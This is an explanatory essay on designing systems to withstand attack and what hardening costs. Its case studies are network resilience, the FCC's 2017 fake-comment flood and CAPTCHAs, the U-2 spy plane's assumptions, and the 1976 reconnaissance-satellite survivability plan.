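# Designing Systems for Normal Operation or for Attack, and What Hardening Costs

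## What it means to design for normal operation or for attack

Engineers usually design a system to keep working under everyday conditions, in which parts wear out, users mistype, and the weather turns bad. These conditions are benign because faults and odd inputs occur by chance and nobody is trying to make the system fail. Conditions are adversarial when an opponent chooses inputs or actions to make the system fail or to turn it to the opponent's own use. A door lock, for example, faces both rust, which is a chance fault, and burglars who try to pick it.

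Hardening means changing a system so that it keeps working, or fails safely, under attack. This usually has a cost, which here means everything given up to harden the system: performance when it is not under attack, money, time, and uses it no longer supports. A retrofit adds protection to a system that was designed or built without it.

### Why spare parts do not stop an attacker

If a pump is out of order one day in a hundred, three pumps that fail independently will all be out on the same day about once in a million days. That estimate depends on the failures being independent. If the pumps share a flaw, an attacker who finds it can stop all three at once, and can do so repeatedly. In *Reliability and Security*, Shostack relays the security researcher Crispin Cowan's point that redundancy deals with random faults, but flaws that attackers induce need other protections.

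*Why Computers Are Insecure* (Schneier on Security, 1999) describes safety engineers as programming "Murphy's computer", where things go wrong by accident, and security engineers as programming "Satan's computer", where an intelligent opponent causes faults at the worst time and in the worst way.

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared how networks respond to random failures and to attacks. They simulated two networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, every node had roughly the same number of links. In the other, most nodes had only a few links and a small number of hubs had very many, as on the Internet. They measured the average length of the shortest path between two nodes. Removing 5% of the hub network's nodes at random left that length unchanged, because a random choice nearly always picks a node with few links. Removing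 the 5% with the most links doubled it. On a map of the real Internet from around 2000, removing 2.5% of nodes at random had no effect, while removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled the path length.

The evenly wired network is just as instructive. It has no hubs to aim at, so targeted removal did it little more harm than random removal. But its paths were longer than the hub network's to begin with, and they grew steadily under random losses that the hub network absorbed. The design with less to fear from a targeted attack did the ordinary job worse. (The simulated attacker had a complete map and could remove a hub as easily as any other node, which flatters most real attackers.)

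Some safety engineers think the distinction between chance and malice is drawn too sharply. In *The Intertwining of Safety and Security*, Driscoll (2016), of Honeywell, argued that at very strict reliability targets, around one in ten million, chance can produce anything a human attacker could, so a system correctly designed for safety would already handle the attacks that affect safety. He allowed one exception, coordinated attacks on independent components. This exception is large because the pump arithmetic assumes independence. Few designers work to such strict targets anyway.

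The most difficult opponent is an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and changes the attack to suit it. Designers cannot prepare for every opponent, so they write a threat model, which states who may attack, what they can do and know, and what they want. Bennett (1988), in *Survivability Considerations in the Design of Space Power Systems*, gives a partial example from the US Department of Energy. Every weapon he attributed to a country was Soviet. The list included an interceptor that flew close to a satellite and exploded, a nuclear-armed missile, and ground-based lasers. The example is partial because he described what the weapons could do but expressly left intent aside.

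Bennett also counted spare satellites in orbit among the defences. This qualifies the point about pumps, because spares do help against an attacker who needs another weapon to destroy each one.

### A public web form in four cases

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, takes public comments before it changes its rules, mostly through a website. In a letter to a Senate subcommittee, the FCC (2018) described a policy of "openness and ease of use". To file a short comment, a person named the proceeding, gave a name and address, and typed the comment, without having to prove their identity. From 2016, an automated channel also let software file comments in bulk. The FCC used commercial tools against malware and cyber-attacks, so its threat model apparently included intruders. It seems to have given less attention to people who would submit false information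 through the ordinary form.

A common way to harden such a form is a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. In 2018 the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, proposed adding one, or something similar, according to ABA Journal's *FCC Chairman Pai*. With and without it, the form's performance looks roughly like this:

| | Nobody attacking | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard form | Quick, open to everyone, handles bulk filing | Fakes swamp the genuine comments |
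| Form with a CAPTCHA | Slower; some honest people fail or give up | Stops crude spam; purpose-built bots and hired solvers get through |

The standard form came under attack in 2017, when the FCC set out to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. The FCC received about 22 million comments. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reported the New York attorney general's findings that 18 million of them were fake and that a broadband industry campaign had paid for millions of these. A college student apparently sent about 7.7 million more, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*, though ITPro's *Most comments in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake* puts the number at 9.3 million.

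The burden a CAPTCHA would have placed on honest commenters has to be inferred from other websites. For *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 paid online workers solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs. The common picture puzzles, in which the user picks out squares showing some object, typically took 15 to 26 seconds, and people got about 81% right. In a follow-up, 174 of the 574 people who started (30%) gave up before the end, although they were being paid. That rate is a loose guide at best, because each person faced ten puzzles in a row and there was no comparison group without puzzles. Some may have left out of boredom or over the pay.

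Casey Henry, a marketing researcher, came closer to a direct comparison. He ran CAPTCHAs on half of a group of fifty websites for three months, then swapped the halves. According to an account of the test by DealerOn, a web vendor, spam submissions fell from 91 to 11, while failed attempts to submit a form rose from zero to 159. Angeles's *CAPTCHAs' Effect on Conversion Rates* quotes Henry's warning that the failures could have been spam or people who gave up. The CAPTCHA turned away about 7% of honest users if all the failures were people, and none if they were all bots. The test is small, old and reported second-hand, but the same ambiguity arises whenever a system blocks requests, because there is rarely proof of who sent them.

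Henry's spammers were probably not targeting his fifty sites in particular, but someone who wants to flood a specific proceeding will adapt. Searles and colleagues collected published results for bots and found them at least as accurate as people on every type of CAPTCHA where they could compare the two. The bots scored 85% on picture puzzles and close to 100% on distorted text. These figures come from separate papers that tested different versions, so they allow only a rough comparison. An attacker can also pay people in a "CAPTCHA farm" to solve the puzzles by hand.

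General-purpose AI agents are less reliable at solving CAPTCHAs. *HLL* (2026) tested eight of them and found that their performance varied sharply between types of CAPTCHA and dropped on cluttered pages. This variation gives a website limited protection, because an attacker only needs a tool that works on the type that site uses.

### Four kinds of cost

The lost seconds and failed attempts are a loss of performance. The other three kinds of cost come in different units.

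Money is the easiest cost to see. Gizmodo's *FCC Blames Fake-Comment Flood on System It Recently Spent Millions Modernizing* reported that the FCC spent close to $3 million overhauling its comment system between 2013 and 2015. After the flood of fake comments, the agency planned to rebuild the system again, which would have been a retrofit.

Hardening can also be delayed. The comment website suffered disruptions in May 2017. Fourteen months later, in July 2018, Pai's request for the money was still before the appropriations committees of Congress, and the old form was still in use.

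The legitimate uses lost to hardening are the hardest losses to count, because people who never get through leave little trace. Campaign groups legitimately collect thousands of near-identical comments from real supporters, and a filter against bulk filing would catch those comments first. Federal Times' *Can the government stop fake comments on its rules without alienating citizens* (2020) reports that one speaker at a federal meeting on fake comments did not want to crack down on something "completely normal, permissible, constitutionally valid". The British government's guidance to its web teams, *Using CAPTCHAs* (2017), warns that the puzzles make a service harder to use for some people, including disabled people.

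A measurement that covers only one kind of burden will therefore understate the total. Searles and colleagues acknowledge that their solving times describe people who are willing to solve CAPTCHAs, so the average leaves out anyone who cannot or will not solve them.

### Five possible responses

Hardening is one of five broad options a designer has for dealing with a threat, and the FCC's case has some trace of each.

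1. Harden the system. Pai's CAPTCHA belongs here. So does a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure: ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) urges agencies to use software that strips out duplicates. An adaptive attacker has an obvious reply. Schneier on Security (2021) pointed out that investigators caught the 2017 campaign because it was relatively crude, and that AI can produce genuine-seeming comments at scale. Few of those would be duplicates.

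2. Build a second system for attack conditions and leave the first alone. The FCC also takes comments on paper, by post, courier or hand, with an original and a copy of each. It did not present paper as a defence, but millions of fakes would be expensive to print and deliver, and paper would still work if the website went down.

3. Switch to a restricted mode when needed. After the disruptions of May 2017, FCC staff added a control that lets people keep using the site during heavy bot activity. The British guidance takes a similar line and allows CAPTCHAs only where a service detects suspicious activity and has evidence that the alternatives will not work. Honest users then pay the cost only some of the time, provided that somebody notices the attack early enough.

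4. Protect by agreement or rules. New York imposed penalties of $4.4 million on three companies that had collected fraudulent comments, according to ITPro. This leaves the form as easy to use as before. It works only against attackers whom the authorities can find and who have something to lose.

5. Accept the risk. Pai said that the FCC had erred on the side of inclusiveness and ease of filing, as Next TV's *FCC: Rulemakings Aren't Opinion Polls* reported. When people complained that somebody had filed comments under their names, the FCC replied that there were limits on its ability to remove comments from the record, and invited them to file another comment saying so. That may sound feeble, but accepting the risk is the right choice when protection would cost more than the attacks it prevents, a comparison that a break-even formula can make exact.

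### Satellites, inspection equipment and AI systems

The designers of reconnaissance satellites, arms inspectors' instruments and AI systems all have to decide how much ordinary usefulness to sacrifice to withstand an opponent who studies the defence, which makes the three worth comparing. The comparison is weakest when it comes to attackers, because satellites have a few states as opponents, while anyone can attack a public AI service at almost no cost per attempt.

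The number of attempts differs enormously between the two cases. By Bennett's account, the Soviet Union had tested its satellite interceptor a little over 20 times in the two decades since 1968, while one student sent the FCC millions of comments. When attempts take so little effort, a defense that stops nearly all of them can still fail. If a filter stops 99% of attempts, each independent of the last, someone who tries a hundred times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. An adaptive attacker, who learns from each failure, will do better. Treaties and the fear of retaliation can restrain a state from attacking a satellite, but they do very little to restrain an anonymous user.

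## Writing down the assumptions a system rests on: American reconnaissance to 1976

A reviewer who takes over an existing system rarely receives a threat model with it, so the first step is to work out and write down what its designers assumed about the opponent and why. American reconnaissance of the Soviet Union is a good case to practice on because the government has released many of the internal papers and the designers relied on two kinds of assumption. The U-2 spy plane depended on the Soviet Union being unable to do certain things, while the satellites that replaced it came to depend on the Soviet Union continuing to choose not to do things it could.

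### An aircraft built for altitude

In the early 1950s the United States knew very little about Soviet bombers and missiles, and Soviet fighters were attacking aircraft that came near the border. Richard Leghorn, an Air Force reconnaissance officer, thought reconnaissance planes should fly higher. According to *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992), the CIA's own history of the programme, he reasoned that a plane above 60,000 feet (about 18 kilometres) ought to be safe because the best Soviet fighter of the day struggled to reach 45,000 feet. In 1951 he proposed a version of a British bomber, the Canberra, with longer wings, a single pilot and a weaker airframe than military standards required. He calculated that it might reach 67,000 feet as it burned off fuel.

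Joseph Pellegrini, whose unit had to approve the design, wanted every Air Force reconnaissance plane to be fit for combat. He insisted on armour plate and a stronger airframe, and the resulting aircraft, in 1955, could reach only 64,000 feet. These changes were a form of hardening, but they lowered the plane's maximum altitude, which was its main protection on a peacetime spying flight.

Lockheed's Clarence "Kelly" Johnson designed the plane that became the U-2 to withstand 2.5 times the force of gravity, where the military standard was 5.33. To save weight, he attached the tail with three bolts and bolted the wings to the sides of the fuselage instead of running a beam through it. He also left out armour and the hydraulic system that normally helps a pilot move the controls, according to Smithsonian magazine's *That New Black Magic*. The reconnaissance equipment could weigh no more than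 450 pounds. Johnson had so little space to spare that he said he would sell his grandmother for the six more inches the camera's designer requested.

These savings let the plane reach about 70,000 feet but made it very hard to fly. Smithsonian magazine reports that above 65,000 feet, the first U-2s stalled at a speed only six knots below the speed at which they began to shake.

The Air Force turned the design down in June 1954, partly because it had one engine and many officers preferred to have a second. Pedlow and Welzenbach doubt that a second engine would have helped, because a plane that lost one of its two engines deep inside the Soviet Union would have had to descend, leaving it little chance of getting home. The CIA took on the project that November.

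### What had to be true for the U-2 to be safe

Leghorn and his colleagues believed that Soviet radar would miss any aircraft above 65,000 feet. They based this on the American radar sets that the Soviet Union had received as wartime aid. One type could track a target up to 90,000 feet, but a key part burned out quickly, so operators normally left the set off until an early-warning radar had detected something. The early-warning radar reached no higher than 40,000 feet, so it would miss a plane that was already at 65,000 feet when it came into range, and operators would have no reason to switch on the tracking radar.

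Every step of this makes sense if the Soviet Union still had only those sets, but Soviet engineers had kept improving radar after the war. Many advocates of high-altitude flight kept the old belief even after evidence of the improvements arrived.

The planners also assumed that no weapon could reach the plane. In November 1954 a panel under Edwin Land, the founder of Polaroid, told the CIA's director that the plane would fly "well out of the reach of present Russian interceptors". Land set 70,000 feet as the height needed to survive surface-to-air missiles, according to NASA's *Unlimited Horizons*.

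The word "present" implied that the assumption would hold only for a time, and some of those involved tried to estimate how long. John Carter of Lockheed forecast in 1953 that a plane at this height could avoid nearly all Soviet defences until about 1960. Richard Bissell, who ran the project for the CIA, expected about two years of safe flights.

The last assumption was that nobody would be able to trace a crashed U-2 to the United States. The CIA assured President Eisenhower of this because the plane would almost certainly break up and the pilot would die.

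### Four years of warnings

The radar assumption failed on the first operational flight. On 20 June 1956 a U-2 crossed Poland and East Germany, and radar operators there detected it, although they misread its altitude as 42,000 feet. Flights over the Soviet Union followed on 4 and 5 July. On 10 July the Soviet government protested and gave details of both routes. The U-2s' own photographs showed Soviet fighters climbing towards them and falling away.

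Eisenhower had ordered the flights to stop if the Soviet Union discovered or tracked any of them. When it became clear that radar operators would at least notice the planes, he focused on whether they could follow one for most of its route. He stopped the flights after the July protest and again in March 1958, but both times the need for information later led him to set aside his condition and allow more. He allowed the second resumption, in the summer of 1959, because of a dispute in Washington over how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

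Meanwhile the CIA tried to retrofit protection. Engineers strung wires around the airframe to scatter radar waves, which lowered the plane's maximum altitude by 1,500 feet, according to Pedlow and Welzenbach. A Lockheed executive remembered a far worse effect, telling Smithsonian magazine that the plane could not reach its proper height at all. A detailed Soviet complaint about a flight on 1 March 1958 showed that the anti-radar devices had not worked, and the CIA abandoned them. Dark paint made the plane harder for fighter pilots to see and reduced its altitude by only about 250 feet. A stronger engine then added 2,500 feet, which more than made up for the loss from the paint.

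Altitude kept fighters away from the U-2 but did not protect it from the SA-2, a Soviet surface-to-air missile. By 1960 the planners knew that the missile was a serious danger if its crews had enough warning, and they routed flights around known sites. On 9 April Soviet radar tracked a U-2 from early in its flight. Pedlow and Welzenbach think the logical step was to recommend ending the flights, and they fault Bissell for not doing so. They blame the lure of what each new flight might find, and overconfidence after years in which every attempted interception had failed.

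The next flight was the first meant to cross the whole Soviet Union. On 1 May 1960, Soviet radar picked up Francis Gary Powers's plane before it reached the border. Four and a half hours into the mission, a missile exploded just behind the plane at 70,500 feet. It came from a site near Sverdlovsk that the planners had not known about.

Powers survived, and enough of the plane survived for the Soviet government to put it on display. American officials had announced that a weather plane was missing, a story that could hold only if the pilot was dead. They had reason to doubt he would be, because other pilots had survived bailing out at extreme heights and earlier U-2 crashes had left much of the aircraft intact. A summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later, and Eisenhower ended the flights over the Soviet Union, so Carter's forecast had been about right.

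### From CORONA to KENNEN

The first successful photographic satellite, CORONA, flew in August 1960, less than four months after the loss of Powers's plane. Berkowitz (2011) points out in *The National Reconnaissance Office at 50 Years* that the Soviet Union had set the precedent for orbiting over other countries with Sputnik in 1957. That made it awkward for Moscow to object to satellites as it had to the U-2.

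CORONA satellites were small, did not last long, and dropped their exposed film to earth in capsules. The United States launched well over a hundred by 1972, so losing one usually meant waiting for the next. HEXAGON, which first flew in 1971, was about the size of a bus and carried far more film, but the United States launched only twenty. KENNEN, which first flew in December 1976, sent its pictures down by radio, so it could not run out of film and analysts did not have to wait for a capsule. A larger satellite could also carry a larger mirror, which gives sharper pictures.

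By 1976 President Ford's staff were describing a trend towards "a smaller number of larger, more sophisticated satellites" in an order that the State Department has since published as *National Security Decision Memorandum 333*. The trend made good sense if nobody was going to attack, but it meant that an opponent would need fewer weapons to blind the United States and that lost satellites would take longer to replace.

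### Space as a sanctuary

Officials used the word "sanctuary" for a space in which satellites could work without fear of attack. People who trusted in the sanctuary were relying on Soviet restraint, since nobody could have thought that attack was technically impossible. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in *ASAT Arms Control* (1985), recounts that the United States tested the first anti-satellite weapon in 1959, when a missile launched from a bomber passed within 20 miles of an American satellite. From 1963 to 1970 American forces kept nuclear-armed interceptors on Pacific islands.

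From 1972 they had a legal reason to, because that year the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and the SALT I interim agreement, which limited missiles. Neither side would let inspectors roam its territory, so each would check the other's compliance with "national technical means". Both understood this phrase to include photographic satellites, although the texts did not say so. In both agreements each party "undertakes not to interfere with" the other's national technical means, as long as the other party uses them in line with generally recognised principles of international law.

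*ASAT Arms Control* lists the gaps in this promise. Either side could develop, test and deploy weapons able to destroy the protected satellites, as long as it did not use them. The promise covered only systems used to verify compliance with the agreements, not satellites that supported military forces in combat. One satellite might do both jobs, since the same photographs could be used to count missile silos for a treaty or to pick targets for a bomber.

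The promise was weakest in war. In peacetime, blinding the other side's satellites would put the whole agreement at risk, and both sides wanted to keep it. Once they were fighting, losing it would matter little. In *Final Report of the Ad Hoc NSC Space Panel*, a summary for the White House, Smith reported the advisers' view that the Soviet Union would decide whether to attack satellites according to the military value of doing so. A state at war might also invoke the right of self-defence preserved in the United Nations Charter to justify such an attack.

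These agreements have since ended. New START, the later treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, contained a similar promise but expired in February 2026. The general treaties still in force offer less protection. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and calls for states to consult before doing anything that might harm others' peaceful activities in space, but it does not ban interceptors that carry conventional explosives. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear explosions in space, including test detonations of nuclear anti-satellite weapons.

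### How Washington dropped the assumption

The Soviet Union tested anti-satellite weapons from 1968 to 1971, and American officials did not think the threat serious enough to need a response. The tests then stopped for about five years, during which HEXAGON went into service, and resumed in 1976.

On 26 April 1976 Brent Scowcroft, Ford's national security adviser, told the president that the Soviet Union had just carried out its second anti-satellite test in two months. His memorandum, *Soviet Anti-Satellite Capability* (Scowcroft, 1976), passed on the interim findings of a panel of technical consultants. The panel thought that the Soviet Union probably already had a limited ability to destroy satellites in low orbits, and saw no evidence that it could reach high ones. Even this was probably enough to stop American satellite photography for "periods up to years", if Moscow was willing to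 accept the consequences of attacking.

The panel also said that the technology for several countermeasures was ready, but that the lack of a clear government policy on the use of space had held up development for years. Scowcroft agreed, and wrote that the country depended heavily on a small number of low-altitude satellite missions and had done very little to protect them.

Ford's answer came in July, in National Security Decision Memorandum 333. He kept the treaties as a first line of protection and added six objectives for the satellites themselves:

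1. Give clear and timely warning of any attack.
2. Confirm whether somebody has actually interfered with a critical satellite.
3. Leave enough time to choose a political or military response before a critical capability is lost.
4. Provide a balanced level of survivability, in proportion to what each mission needs, against threats including interceptors, lasers and electronic interference.
5. Substantially increase the resources an attacker would need.
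6. Stop an opponent from exploiting the radio links that control the satellites and carry their data.

None of these requires every satellite to survive. The first three concern knowing about an attack and having time to respond, so they would be worth meeting even for a satellite that was eventually destroyed. The fourth leaves open the hardest choice, which is deciding what each mission needs. Ford asked for a first plan by 30 November 1976, and the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the spy satellites, had to work out what his request meant for them.

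In January 1977 he also decided, in *National Security Decision Memorandum 345*, that the United States should have an anti-satellite weapon. The panel wanted the weapon mainly to destroy the Soviet satellites that helped to aim missiles at American ships, and had told Scowcroft that it would not protect American satellites. Smith reported that some intelligence officials feared it would encourage the Soviet Union to interfere more with American reconnaissance. Their objection is fair, since a country that relies on an opponent's restraint has a reason to avoid weakening that restraint.

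President Carter set out the new position in 1978 in *Presidential Directive/NSC–37*, which the State Department has published. It required planners to match each system's survivability to how much the country would need it in crisis and war, the threat, and what else could do the job. For critical missions, they had to consider spreading the work over several systems and keeping very tough emergency systems with limited capability in reserve. The intelligence programme now had to be able to operate "in a hostile environment". Carter also declared that deliberate interference with a working satellite infringed its owner's sovereign rights, and sought a treaty banning anti-satellite weapons. He was still trying to keep space a sanctuary for satellites, but their designers could no longer assume they would be safe from attack.

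### Whether the early designers chose badly

The early designers' choice was defensible because the U-2 needed to fly high and be ready soon. Johnson promised a flying aircraft by August 1955, while the sturdier plane the Air Force preferred would not have reached even the prototype stage before the following spring. Accepting a fragile aircraft gave the United States nearly four years of photographs it could not get any other way. According to Berkowitz, these largely settled a dispute over whether the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range bombers.

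The argument is similar for the satellites. The Soviet Union is not known to have destroyed an American satellite in the sixteen years after CORONA's first success, and doing so could have started a war. Protection would have added cost and weight to the satellites throughout those years, with no known benefit. This suggests that a designer in 1960 was right to use the weight for cameras, though it does not prove that the risk was small, because a country can be lucky for sixteen years.

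The defence is less convincing for the early 1970s, because by then the Soviet Union had tested a weapon and the United States was moving to satellites that were harder to replace. More importantly, judging by the panel's account, officials had apparently never weighed the risk and accepted it. They had no policy for making that decision, so the satellites stayed unprotected by default.

### Questions to ask of any system

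These cases suggest some questions for a reviewer, whatever the system does.

- What must the opponent be unable to do, and what must the opponent merely be unwilling to do? An inability tends to last for as long as it takes to build something, and there may be signs of the work. Willingness can change in a day.
- What evidence supports each assumption, and how old is it? The belief about Soviet radar rested on equipment from the previous war.
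- What would show that an assumption has failed, and who has to act when it does? Write the trigger down beforehand, and require anyone who waives it to give reasons. Eisenhower had a trigger but relaxed it under pressure.
- What happens if the assumption fails completely? A plan that works only if the pilot dies and the wreckage burns is not much of a plan.
- How much more do people depend on the system now than when its designers made the assumption, and how quickly could they replace it?
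- Who accepted the risk, and when? If nobody can name a person and a date, the decision has probably not been made yet.

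## Choosing which functions must survive an attack: the 1976 satellite plan

After identifying the assumptions a system rests on, a reviewer has to decide what the system must still do under attack. Few owners can afford to protect everything equally. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Survivability Enhancement Action Plan* (1976), which the US government declassified in June 2025, is a useful model because the planners made this decision in stages and were frank about how rough their answers were. They wrote the plan in about two months, in response to an order President Ford gave in July 1976.

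The planners began with the reason the satellites had so little protection. The guidance for buying them had long stated that they were mainly for technical intelligence and checking treaties, that they steadied both sides in a crisis, and that they were therefore safe from attack. Officials had no clear policy on protecting satellites, but the guidance gave designers a reason to leave protection out. The planners thought changing this policy would do more good than anything else the study could produce.

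### Ten levels of conflict

A satellite that is vital in one kind of conflict can be much less useful in another. A working group from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies therefore drew up ten situations, which the planners used for the rest of their work. The list began with peacetime interference with satellites, followed by a crisis between the United States and the Soviet Union, and ended with limited nuclear strikes and full nuclear war.

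Three conventional wars came in between: one that did not involve the Soviet Union, such as Vietnam; one between the United States and the Soviet Union; and one between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The group counted each war twice because national leaders would want information that helped them control escalation, while commanders would want information that helped them fight.

### Scoring the satellites

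For each situation, the planners estimated what information people would need and which needs mattered most. They then judged how well each satellite could meet those needs and how much people would use it. These are the scores for three photographic satellites in six of the ten situations. GAMBIT and HEXAGON returned their pictures on film, unlike KENNEN.

| Situation | GAMBIT | HEXAGON | KENNEN |
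|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime, with interference | 43 | 66 | 126 |
| War without the Soviet Union, military support | 14 | 35 | 80 |
| NATO–Warsaw Pact war, controlling escalation | 19 | 38 | 109 |
| NATO–Warsaw Pact war, military support | 19 | 38 | 112 |
| Limited nuclear strikes | 23 | 35 | 93 |
| Full nuclear war | 18 | 33 | 86 |

The scores have no units, so only comparisons between them are meaningful. KENNEN scored a little under twice as much as HEXAGON in peacetime and nearly three times as much in a NATO war. From peacetime to a NATO war, HEXAGON's score fell by more than 40% and KENNEN's by less than 15%.

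The likely reason is how long the pictures took to arrive. Someone counting missile silos for a treaty can wait for the next film capsule, because silos take a long time to build and do not move, but a president who wants to know whether tank divisions have left their barracks needs pictures sooner.

The planners then sorted the satellites into three groups. KENNEN was among the "most critical". The "least critical" included HEXAGON, GAMBIT and Program 989, a series of small low-orbit satellites that intercepted signals. The Space Review's *Battle for the heavens* notes that none of the satellites in the lowest group delivered its data quickly. The government still withholds the other names, but the article guesses that the top group also included high-altitude satellites that intercepted signals, and that the middle group included PARCAE, which watched ships.

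These rankings depended heavily on judgement. KENNEN had not yet flown, so its scores were forecasts. The planners did the scoring and suggested that somebody with the proper authority should check it. They used the scores only to form broad groups and ignored the exact order within each group, which was sensible because scoring errors large enough to erase the difference between 38 and 35 would still leave 109 well above both.

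The ranking also measured the satellites' usefulness in a confrontation rather than their overall value. The planners acknowledged that this departed from the satellites' traditional peacetime roles. HEXAGON could be excellent at checking treaties and still be a poor candidate for expensive protection, because that work could pause during a war.

### Matching threats to countermeasures

The planners judged that the Soviet Union could already interfere with or destroy any American reconnaissance satellite. The April panel had found a threat only to satellites in low orbits. Part of the difference may be due to the word "interfere", which covers jamming a satellite's radio as well as destroying it.

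In their threat model, the planners separated what the Soviet Union had demonstrated from what it probably had and what they expected it to build. They thought the United States would see the construction or testing of some future weapons but would probably miss the development of ground-based jammers. Designers can delay protection against a weapon if they expect to see it being developed; otherwise, they have to prepare early.

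The planners then listed possible countermeasures for each threat, including these:

| Threat | Countermeasures |
|---|---|
| Interceptor that explodes near the satellite | Move well in advance; deceive or jam the interceptor's homing sensor; have more satellites or launch replacements quickly |
| Laser on the ground | Turn the satellite to protect it; avoid passing over the laser; harden the satellite |
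| Hostile commands sent to the satellite | Encrypt the command link and lock out other senders |
| Jamming | Use radio signals that are harder to jam |
| Sabotage of ground stations or launch vehicles | Improve physical security |

Moving a satellite would protect it from the existing interceptor only for a time. The planners still thought it worthwhile, because the satellite could keep collecting in the meantime and the Soviet Union would have to spend more on each interception.

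Sabotage belongs in the table because a satellite is of little use without the ground station that controls it. The planners considered the security of ground sites a major concern because they were easy to attack, and the office had started work on the problem about 18 months earlier. The Space Review gives the example of a control centre in Sunnyvale, California, that an attacker could have hit with rocket-propelled grenades from a pickup truck on the nearby freeway. A reviewer who ranks satellites but forgets their ground stations could protect the satellites and still leave the system open to attack from the ground.

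The planners also listed an American anti-satellite weapon as a possible defence against a future laser-armed interceptor, contrary to the April panel's advice to Scowcroft.

The planners first said their measures had a high probability of being effective, then admitted that nobody had studied most of them exhaustively and that their true effectiveness would often be unknown until someone used them. The admission is more believable, because it is hard to test a defence against a weapon that only the opponent has.

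### What $235 million would have bought

Some measures needed no extra money. The office could get warnings faster by working more closely with the military organisations that tracked Soviet launches. It could also make its telephone conversations more secure and revise its contingency plans to give the president as much time as possible to respond. The planners recommended doing all of this immediately, whatever long-term policy the government chose.

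Beyond that, they proposed a "Minimum Responsible Survivability Program". It would have cost about $235 million over six years, peaking at about $57 million in one year. The National Reconnaissance Office did not have the money in its budget. The programme would have made it harder for the Soviet Union to exploit the satellites' radio links, provided warning and confirmation of attacks, and protected existing satellites where that was cost-effective.

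The planners expected the programme to give high confidence in less severe situations, historically the most common. In a larger war, individual satellites would still be vulnerable to a dedicated Soviet attack. The programme was therefore strongest in the conflicts where the Soviet Union had least reason to attack them. It was still a reasonable purchase, because encryption and warning would be useful in almost any conflict, but it could not be relied on to keep KENNEN working through a war with the Soviet Union.

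The total was probably too low. The planners warned that all their figures were rough, and that spending seemed to fall in the later years only because they had costed specific projects planned for the near future. They thought spending was more likely to level off.

The planners acknowledged that the exact ranking of the satellites had little effect on this programme. Its measures were useful in nearly all ten situations, so there was little need to choose between them. A ranking matters more when the next items are so expensive that the owner can protect only one or two systems.

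Replacing lost satellites was one of those expensive items. The planners called keeping a spare ready very expensive, and even with one the office typically needed 40 to 45 days to replace a satellite. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by comparison, lasted thirteen days. If the attack had also destroyed a ground station, a new satellite might not have helped.

The office's usual way of buying satellites made them harder to replace. In *Fiscal Year 1978 National Reconnaissance Program*, Cook (1977), the office's deputy director, told a Senate subcommittee that it traditionally ran no more than five to seven large programmes and kept a "minimum inventory". This saved money as long as no one attacked the satellites, because the office had time to build a replacement when one wore out. The planners wanted to investigate simpler satellites that the office could launch quickly and operate without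 the usual ground stations.

### Hardening a finished design and designing for attack

The planners' main finding about cost was that fully hardening the existing satellites would become rapidly more expensive for more severe conflicts, while its effectiveness would rise only slowly. They gave no figures, but the pattern is plausible because the first measures, such as encrypting a command link, are fairly cheap and stop a whole class of attack. Later measures, such as a second ground station or a spare satellite, are each very expensive, and a determined opponent can often get around them.

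They said they could not work out the trade-off without knowing which conflict and which missions mattered most, and they asked higher authority to decide that first. But Ford's order, as published by the State Department, had told the defence and intelligence chiefs to choose each satellite's protection according to its mission in each scenario. Each level of government was to some extent waiting for the other to decide what had to survive.

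How steeply hardening costs rise also depends on the weapon. Fetter (1988), in *Protecting Our Military Space Systems*, cited an estimate that making a satellite ten times more resistant to a continuous laser beam might add about 10% to its cost, and the attacker would then need a laser ten times as powerful. However, no reasonable amount of hardening would save a satellite from a direct hit or from a nuclear warhead aimed at it alone. Hardening might therefore be worth its cost against lasers, but money for protecting satellites from interceptors would be better spent on something else.

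Most of the 1976 proposals were retrofits, so the planners expected them to be only partly effective. They wanted survivability to become one of the criteria for judging a satellite's performance. Designers would balance it against the other criteria throughout the satellite's life, and senior officials would consider it when they approved funding. In a joint study with the National Security Agency on resisting jamming, for example, engineers were looking at antenna design and how the system encoded and processed signals, so that they would not have to rely only on adding "black box" equipment later.

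Starting early also lets a designer change the number of satellites. Fetter argued that buying more of the same satellite is usually a poor defence, because a weapon worth building to attack some number of satellites is probably worth building to attack twice as many. But replacing a few complex satellites with many simple, cheap ones might give the defender the advantage. By 1976 it was too late to make that change to HEXAGON.

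This case for early design is persuasive, but it rests on engineering judgement, since nobody built both a hardened KENNEN and an ordinary one to compare them. Early protection can also be a mistake, as it was when the Air Force insisted on armour for a spy plane that depended on altitude. Early design reliably lets designers make the trade-off deliberately, while they can still change the weight, power and fuel.

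### A ranking based on preventing nuclear war

The National Reconnaissance Office ranked only its own satellites and asked how useful they would be to the United States. Fetter considered American military satellites more broadly and asked which ones had to survive for nuclear deterrence to remain stable. He placed their missions roughly in this order:

1. **Attack warning and communications.** Warning satellites could detect missile launches 15 minutes earlier than radar, which doubled the time available for a decision. They also provided independent confirmation that an attack was real. Communications mattered because Fetter was less worried about whether enough nuclear weapons would survive a first strike than about whether leaders could still command them.
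2. **Navigation and the detection of nuclear explosions.** These would help American forces hit well-protected targets and judge the results, but the United States could retaliate against most targets without them.
3. **Weather and photographic reconnaissance.** Both were valuable in peacetime and in conventional wars, but less important to nuclear deterrence.

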